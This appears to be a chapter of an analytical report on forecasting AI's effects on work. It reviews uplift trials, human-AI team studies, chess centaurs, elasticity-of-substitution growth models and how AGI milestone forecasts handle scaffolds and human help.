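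The machines are harder to count in office and laboratory work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. A scientist who has to return to every third request would struggle to oversee hundreds of agents. But a follow-up may take ten seconds or an hour, and scientists may correct an answer without telling ChatGPT, so the figure is only a rough measure of the human work that remains.

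### Beginners with AI help

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Safety researchers have studied it closely in biology because they fear a model could supply the expertise a malicious beginner lacks. Some safety rules use uplift to decide when requirements apply.

Language models help beginners a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background and some programming experience did longer computing tasks. Those with a language model were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did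 better still, so on those tests the beginners added nothing to the models' answers and sometimes lost part of them.

Laboratory work is a harder test because the model can't carry out the physical steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models beforehand but received no instructions for the laboratory tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus.

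*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that only 5.2% of the group with models (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without (about five). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. Active Site, which ran the trial, emphasises the positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

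The result surprised most of the biologists and professional forecasters who had made predictions. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of the risk. Their surprise is understandable, since OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting in their own specialities. Such tests measure how well a model answers an expert's well-formed question, but a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. Righetti also notes that 40% of participants never uploaded a picture to a model, although a picture might have helped it find the fault. Participants may have used the models badly, in which case more practice would raise the uplift even with the same models.

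*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so part of the obstacle has since shrunk. Many people had instead explained the result by tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from doing a thing. If that were the only obstacle, better models would help beginners little. It is still uncertain how many more beginners would now finish the work, because someone with good advice can still lack the manual skill to follow it. Finding out would require repeating the trial with newer models, four of which came out while the 2025 trial was running.

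Physical ability matters less when the finished product is a document. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports an experiment that Bocconi University ran with the company in 2026. Access to ChatGPT improved the work of more than 1,000 students on a realistic assignment and helped them close a gap in expertise. Training in causal reasoning improved their work in a different way, so the model did not make the training redundant.

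People can do better work with a model without learning to do that work themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants with AI help did better at first, but when it was removed after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Trials this short cannot show the effects of years of use. If the effect accumulates, it will matter most for people whose job is to step in when a machine fails, because they will have had the least practice at the work they must take over.

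### People and machines on the same task

The biology tests in which models did better alone are part of a wider pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But people and AI together did worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone.

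The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but the two together scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it when it is right.

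These experiments used AI systems that are now outdated, and most predate capable chatbots. The pattern may still hold. If it does, then as models overtake people at more tasks, more combinations will resemble the hotel-review case, and a person who checks every answer will make the results worse. But hardly any of the experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the job, so they provide little evidence about arrangements like Waymo's, in which a human helper deals with a strange road closure while the software handles the braking.

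To predict the effect of giving doctors an AI system, a forecaster needs to compare doctors who use it with doctors alone, and a gain of 0.64 would be good news. To predict whether hospitals will still need doctors for the task, the forecaster needs to compare doctors who use the system with the AI alone.

### Experienced programmers, 2025 and 2026

Experts can also lose time by using AI. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

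The slowdown occurred among a small group of programmers who knew their own code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to programmers in general. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up may be the more lasting finding, because they were experts judging work they did every day. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them therefore deserve little weight on their own.

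When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers took about 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took about 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models did speed programmers up appreciably, and that the raw figures probably understate the gain because some programmers declined to take part or kept tasks out of the study. They expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held tasks back.

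A trial of an AI coding tool can miss a real saving if programmers leave out the tasks where AI helps. Suppose every task takes two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the programmer keeps all the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the researchers will measure no saving. As the tool becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes a fair trial harder to run. Many programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time from start to finish of one task no longer measured how much of their own time it took.

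In two years, the same kind of worker went from being slowed down by AI to working faster with it. Anyone forecasting from the 2025 result alone would have expected the tools to do little for experts, and that forecast would have been out of date within months.

### Chess teams after Deep Blue

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together on one task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an open tournament with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credits their skill at directing the computers, and says that Hydra, a specialised chess machine, was no match for a strong player with a fairly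 weak laptop.

People could still help because the programs of the time calculated very well but misjudged some long-term plans. A person who knew these weaknesses could compare several programs and tell them which moves to analyze further. The programs then got better at planning too, and by the late 2010s a player who overruled a top program was much more likely to make its move worse than better. Nobody can date the change exactly, because tournaments for teams of people and programs had become rare. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results how much a person contributes.

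Teams of people and chess computers kept an advantage over computers alone for perhaps ten to twenty years after Deep Blue beat the best human player. Anyone who concluded from Deep Blue's victory that people had nothing left to add was wrong for that whole period. A forecaster in 2005 could as easily have made the opposite mistake of concluding that a person with a machine would always beat a machine alone.

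Forecasts that rely on human helpers need two dates. The first is when the machine becomes useful with help, which can be years before it could manage alone. The second is when the help stops improving the result. Anyone who predicts that AI will assist radiologists or programmers without replacing them is describing the period between those dates, and should say how long it will last. The ten or twenty years it lasted in chess is a poor guide for other work, because chess programs improved at a different pace from today's models and chess games have a clear winner.

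Helpers may also stay after the second date. A chess player could help the team only by improving its moves, so the player had nothing left to do once that was no longer possible. Waymo's most senior helpers talk to the police and passengers after a collision and arrange a tow truck. Somebody will still have to do this however well the software drives, because other people will sometimes run into Waymo's cars.

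## Alternative routes and bottlenecks: the arithmetic of substitution

A driverless taxi service needs software that brakes in time, people who respond when the software requests help, and staff who deal with collisions. It cannot run if any of these is missing. But there may be several routes to building such a service, and only one has to work. To estimate when an effect will occur, a forecaster therefore needs one rule for combining alternative routes and another for combining the requirements within each route.

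### Any route will do, but every step must work

Suppose someone forecasts that by the end of 2030 at least half the small firms in some country will get their annual accounts done for a tenth of today's price, with no more errors than now. A model could do the books alone. A model could do most of the work and pass doubtful entries to an accountant who covers hundreds of firms. Or the government could simplify its rules until ordinary software was enough. The forecaster gives these routes chances of 20%, 25% and 15% (all the figures in this example are invented). If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

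> 1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.15) = 49%.

Although each route is unlikely to work, the effect has about a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who asked only whether a model could do the bookkeeping alone would have put that chance at 20%.

Assuming that the routes are independent tends to overstate the chance that at least one works, because one obstacle can block several. Suppose every route requires software to have access to firms' bank records, and the chance of that is 50%. With access, the routes have chances of 40%, 50% and 30%. Each route has the same overall chance as before, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7), or just under 40%. In the extreme case, the less likely routes work only when the likeliest one does, so they add nothing and the chance is 25%.

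A route works only if every necessary step works. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so five steps at 90% each give 0.9⁵, or 59%. If shared causes make the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all five succeed is higher, up to 90%. A forecaster who assumes independence everywhere will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that a long route works and overestimate the benefit of having many routes.

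A route can never be more likely to work than its least likely step. With three steps at 95% and one at 30%, the route has a 26% chance, and perfecting the three good steps would raise it only to 30%. But if there is a separate 40% chance that some tool can do the weak step instead, the chance for that step rises to 58% and the chance for the route to 50%. The 40% has to account for everything the tool requires, such as someone to maintain it.

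### The speed limit

These rules give the chance that an effect arrives, but not how large it will be. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work on a 100-day project 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The fast part now takes 0.9 days and the slow part still takes ten, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

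> 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even infinite speed on 90% of the work would make the project only ten times faster. If the AI also did half of the remaining 10%, so that 95% of the work became 100 times faster, the project would be about 17 times faster.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the same reasoning to an imaginary economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double. Amdahl's law gives almost exactly that result if each activity initially took half the work and people want essays and buildings in fixed proportions. If people would accept many more essays in place of some buildings, the gain would be larger.

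### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. The standard formula for output Y is

> Y = (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ + … + aₙxₙʳ)^(1/r), with elasticity 1/(1 − r).

Each x is the amount of an input, each a is that input's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The parameter r can be any number up to 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses this elasticity for AI and human skill, with r = −1 when the two depend strongly on each other and r = 0.8 when AI can easily replace the skill. The table shows what happens when one of two equally weighted inputs grows 100-fold and the other stays the same.

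| r | Elasticity | What the formula becomes | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Ordinary average | 50.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | Between the two | 43 times |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | Geometric mean | 10 times |
| −1 | 1/2 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 times |
| −3 | 1/4 | Close to the smallest input | 1.26 times |
| Minus infinity | 0 | The smallest input | None |

At r = 1, the inputs replace each other at a fixed rate, like two brands of petrol in one tank. At r = 0, the formula multiplies the inputs together, so output can grow without limit, but it is zero if any input is zero. At r = −1, the formula is the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues used for teams of coders and writers. It is also Amdahl's law if each x is the speed of a part of the work and each a is that part's share of the time. As r approaches minus infinity, only the scarcest input counts, as with left and right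 shoes.

If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or above, unlimited growth in one input brings unlimited output. Below 1, output has a ceiling, which is twice its starting level in the table's example with r = −1.

The choice of elasticity can therefore strongly affect a forecast. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate of how much output would rise if AI increased the remote workforce a thousandfold and about 34% of tasks could be done remotely. Barnett's optimistic elasticity of 10 gives 300 times as much output, while the pessimistic value of 0.5 gives between 1.5 and 3 times as much. Barnett based these values on how easily work moved online during the Covid pandemic, which is at best indirect evidence about AI.

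### Three scores for GPT-5

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses the same formula to score AI models on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, equally weighted. At r = 1, where strengths can fully offset weaknesses, GPT-5 gets 58% (a point above the total given earlier). The geometric mean gives 16% and the harmonic mean about 0%. Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of r from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

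The score falls so steeply mainly because long-term memory storage scores zero. A zero would make the geometric mean zero too, so Fourati has to replace it with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on the number chosen. Using 0.1% would give about 31%. Fourati also tries a storage score of 30%, with the other scores unchanged. By the same formula, the geometric mean then rises to about 55% and the harmonic mean to about 50%, while the ordinary average rises by only three points. If a file of notes raised the storage score to 30%, most of the gap between the generous and strict scores would disappear.

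The dispute over substitutes is thus a dispute over the value of r. Someone who thinks good reasoning and a file of notes can make up for a lack of memory is choosing a high r. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which implies a low r, although they add up their own scores as if r were 1.

Fourati argues for lower values of r because human abilities depend on one another, and adds that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, where two versions of the model got about 10% and 18%. That is weak support, since an easier test would have matched a higher r. No single r suits every effect, because a proof, a helpline and a hospital ward depend on memory to different degrees. A forecaster therefore has to choose r for the effect in question rather than take it from a theory of intelligence.

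### Why weak links restrain growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the output of the whole economy as the result of many essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The model therefore combines the forecaster's two rules, that any method will do for a given task and that every task has to be done.

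Suppose AI could do some tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. With an elasticity of σ (below 1), output would grow by a factor of

> (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider work that people can do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3 and by half if it were 0.5. Output would more than triple if σ were 0.75, and would have no limit if σ were 1.

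Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite illustration, that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near that much more productive.

The model does not predict stagnation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even if the machines they already used had improved just as fast. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's account of which tasks firms automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what that account implies, most of the evidence that machines improved faster than people disappears. But the mechanism is clear enough. Improving a machine that is already good at its task soon adds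 little to growth, which then comes from moving the next task to a machine. Growth accelerates sharply only when hardly any tasks are left for people.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers forward. Production needs every link to work, so a criminal can stop it by breaking any one of them. Each link is therefore an alternative route for the attacker, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great damage long before it could make anyone much richer.

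### Weak links inside a job

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single worker. In its model, the worker's output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others.

Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among five tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and total quality is the product of the five. A machine then takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. The other four tasks get ten hours each instead of eight, so total quality rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Even a machine that did its task half as well would raise the total by 22%. A poor substitute can therefore be worth having if it frees a person for work that matters more. The assumption about time is generous, though, because few tasks become 25% better with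 25% more attention.

Adding up the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, as many studies do, will therefore overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. Gans thinks this is possible, but that there could also be less work, so firms would need fewer people. The outcome depends partly on whether lower prices and better service attract enough new customers.

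The position of a task in a workflow also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that people are more likely to give a step to AI when they have also given it the neighbouring steps. An AI that does three steps in a row needs a person only at the end, whereas one that does every other step needs a person after each. *Workflows and Automation* adds that workers may keep doing a task a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then changes little, but automating the last few changes a great deal, so a forecast extrapolated from the first few would be too low.

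### When people change the list of tasks

The most serious objection to these models is that the list of tasks changes. Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is something people have always done, such as tilling soil, and treat an ox, a plough or a tractor as a new way of doing it. This fits much of history, including the tomato harvester, which was a new way of picking. It fits phone banking less well, because customers who bank by phone don't need anyone to serve them at a counter.

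Dropping a task takes a term out of the formula. Suppose a job has three equally important tasks and r is −1. If AI makes two of them 100 times faster, the job becomes 2.9 times faster. Also doubling the speed of the third task would make the job 5.8 times faster than it was originally, while eliminating that task would make it 150 times faster. The lower r is, the more a bottleneck slows the job, and the more people gain by finding a way around it.

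Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that in practice inventors would work hardest on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Coey also suggests counting AI as a new kind of worker, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce, but concedes that these changes are far easier to suggest than to model. Incentives alone are also not enough, since strawberry growers have had a strong incentive to mechanise since the 1960s.

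Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies more simply that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13%. The two could agree on the formula and still disagree this much, because the result depends on when robots gain capabilities such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night, which the formula doesn't predict.

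The list of tasks that AI can do also changes. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, examines the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and multiplied the result by a modest saving on each task. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of the models of the time, but not for the AI that exists ten years later. The 2016 list of AI capabilities that Erdil reproduces does not mention programming or mathematics.

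### What people have measured

Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 comes from research on machines and labour in general. They cite a review of many studies that arrives at 0.3, and newer papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them as they became cheaper.

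This is good evidence about the past but weaker evidence about the long run under AI, because an elasticity rises when firms have time to rearrange their work. Jones and Tonetti themselves note that machines replace labour more easily when the set of automated tasks can change than when it is fixed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI. The researchers followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, programmers saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but people did not use new apps more than before.

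Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, such as reviewing code, based on how the gains shrank at each stage. At that value, an unlimited supply of code would raise output of finished software by only 26% if it depends equally on code and review, as in the table's row for r = −3.

The true elasticity could be higher than 0.25 for several reasons. The calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Quartz (2026) points out that code may ship months after someone writes it, and that teams had not had long to reorganise around agents that became common only in mid-2025. The data also show that the tools are moving into later stages, as agents that work alone raised the number of finished changes submitted for review by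 72%, about twice their effect on saved changes. The 0.25 estimate may therefore describe firms that have adopted the tools but not yet changed how they work.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers, using 27 yearly observations from four companies. As computing power became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But the models they experimented on were also growing, so a large experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of computing power, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value possible in theory.

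So the same companies appear to replace one input with the other easily or not at all, depending on what counts as an input. The data are also so poor that Whitfill and Wu had to assume, for instance, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Neither figure deserves much confidence, but the reason they conflict is useful. Clever researchers can replace computing power when small experiments can answer a research question, but not when the question requires a full-sized experiment.

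Forecasters sometimes don't need to know the elasticity. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that researchers who produce eight times as much code do about 2.8 times as much valuable work, almost regardless of the elasticity. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive, but the extra code is worth less. These two effects nearly cancel out, but only because the multiple is close to eight, so the result doesn't hold in general.

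### From an effect to a forecast

A forecaster can start by naming the effect, with limits on quality, cost and scale, as in the forecast about small firms' accounts. The forecaster then lists the routes to that effect, including any that use people or remove the need for the work. After finding the weakest step in each route, the forecaster combines the routes' chances, counting any shared step once.

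In the accounting example, all three routes need access to bank records, which has a 50% chance. Given access, a model working alone has a 40% chance of handling unusual transactions, which it must also do. The route with an accountant needs a model that recognises doubtful entries and an accountant who can cover enough firms, and the chance of having both is about 50%. The last route needs a government willing to simplify its rules, which has a 30% chance. The overall chance that at least one route works is just under 40%, as before.

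Listing the steps also shows which developments would matter. The chance would rise to 50% if a developer released a model that handled every unusual transaction perfectly, but to 79% if banks opened their records to software, even if no model improved. A forecaster who followed only the model's bookkeeping ability would miss the more important development.

The size of the effect needs a separate estimate. If accounts make up 2% of a small firm's costs, cutting their price by 90% saves the firm 1.8% of its costs. The effect on accountants depends partly on what expertise the remaining work requires and whether lower prices will bring in more customers, which are among the questions Gans recommends asking about any occupation. For example, firms that now pay for accounts once a year might want them every month.

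Any list of routes and steps will have gaps. Few people in 1950 would have listed the shipping container as a way to replace dockers, and AT&T discovered only gradually how many jobs its operators did. An overlooked route with an independent 10% chance of working would raise the accounting forecast from 40% to about 46%. Two overlooked steps that every route needs, each with a 90% chance of success, would instead lower the forecast from 40% to about 32%. Forecasters will therefore expect effects too early if they are good at imagining new routes but careless about the steps, and too late if they examine every step of a single route.

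## How milestone forecasts treat substitutes

Unlike the accounting example, most published forecasts give a date for a milestone rather than naming an effect and listing the routes to it. The wording of the milestone determines which routes count. A forecaster can exclude human help or collections of specialised programs, or accept any method that gets the right result. AI may therefore meet one definition years before it meets another.

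### Metaculus and the "unified" system

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. One of its best-known questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The system has to meet four criteria, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives in full:

- It passes a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
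- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

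A single "unified" system has to do all this. It must be able, for instance, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game, and must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that specialise in such tasks.

This clearly excludes a substitute that passes mathematics to one model and Atari to another, even if its users could not tell it from a single system. It also excludes patchwork AGI, which has no clear date of arrival. A model that used a calculator on the SAT would probably pass, since it could still explain its reasoning. A model that wrote a separate learning program and left it to play *Montezuma's Revenge* is harder to classify, because it could be one system with a tool or two systems cobbled together. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote.

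Forecasters have argued over whether the clause achieves its purpose. It is meant to require generality, but it only restricts how the system is built. A developer could train a single network on SAT papers, Winograd schemas and one Atari game. The network would satisfy the clause because the same weights would do every task, yet it might be useless for anything else. Nobody seems to have done this, perhaps because there is little to gain. An early version of the question also required the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. This was another restriction on how the system was built, and outsiders could hardly have checked it. Later versions dropped the limit.

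In late October 2025 the question had about 1,700 forecasters and an estimated date of 17 October 2027. It was evidently still open in March 2026, when Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that only the Atari game remained. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires a single model to do them all. A newer model very likely could, but someone would have to show it, and the Turing test criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer provides a usable standard. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as ambiguous in March 2025.

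A forecast date for this milestone is therefore an estimate of when AI will be able to pass the last of four tests, plus the time it takes someone to run them together. It is weak evidence about AI's effects on jobs or science.

### Unaided machines

AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences, sets different limits on how machines can reach a milestone. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether the machines are feasible and to ignore whether anyone adopts them.

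| Survey of 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the two median dates is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and slow adoption can't explain the gap because the survey excludes it. Part of the explanation may be that "every task" makes respondents think of things like translating a page, whereas "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a head teacher, and of all the steps that connect the tasks in such a job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers. That is reasonable for producing a single headline date, but it hides a sign that respondents see more bottlenecks when they think about whole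 jobs.

"Unaided" rules out only human help. The wording refers to machines in the plural, so a calculator, a search engine or a thousand specialised programs would all be acceptable. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but they would not strictly qualify because they use a human helper for less than two minutes per ride. A forecast of when driverless taxis will affect taxi drivers should not exclude them because of that small amount of help.

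People give very different dates for the same milestone wording. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, most of whom had five years or less of experience in AI. Half of the group expected unaided machines to be able to do every task by 2030.

Jason Lee (2026) makes a more basic complaint, that some forecasts can't be scored because they don't define what they predict. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the AGI 2027 forecast?"), Lee examines the *State of AI Report*, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Each autumn, the report's author scores the previous year's predictions and counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. But the "AGI 2027" prediction doesn't define AGI, so there are no conditions to check.

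Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050. This definition is unusually close to the test for a functional substitute because it sets a minimum quality and a maximum cost without specifying the method. But the cost limit is generous. An employer who pays a bookkeeper £30,000 a year has little reason to use a machine that does the same work for £150,000, so AI could reach this milestone well before it affects bookkeepers.

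### Levels of AGI and the choice of scaffold

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made it a rule to judge AI by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes their "Levels of AGI" scheme, which grades systems from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and separates narrow systems from general ones. Morris accepts that whether a model truly replicates anything humanlike is an important scientific question, but the levels do not depend on the answer.

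Under this rule, Otto's notebook counts as memory if Otto gets to the museum, which suits a forecast of effects. The rule allows workarounds, but they still have to perform the tasks. The scheme includes learning new skills among the tasks a general system has to do, so a substitute that only retrieves old facts would still fall short. The scheme leaves open which tasks to use and how many make a system general, and Morris calls choosing the tasks an active area of research.

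A rule about performance also needs to specify which system's performance counts, as GPT-6 Astra's results showed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard scaffold, or harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold.

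If a forecaster had named 90% on this test as a milestone, nobody could say whether Astra had reached it, because it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold and below 90% with the standard one. Even the lower score includes some help from a scaffold, since the standard one lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. Which score better predicts effects depends on the range of tasks OpenAI's scaffold helps with. If it helps with any unfamiliar software, a firm could use it too, and 99.9% is the more relevant figure. If it helps only with puzzles of this kind, the lower score is a better guide to what the model will do elsewhere.

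### Time horizons and automated coders

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It does not specify which abilities the agent must have. METR gives the model a scaffold and a computer on which to run commands, so the horizon measures the whole system rather than the model alone. The agent may use any program it finds there or writes itself, but no person can step in when it gets stuck.

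In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. It also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months and a working month in nine or ten.

Forecasters underestimated this growth even over a few months. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked the LEAP panel about a stricter version that requires the agent to succeed 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. A model had already reached three hours in April, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost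 everyone underestimated it*.

A long horizon is good evidence that agents can do substantial jobs without help if someone can state the job clearly and check the result. It is weaker evidence that they can do a manager's job, which consists largely of finding out what other people want.

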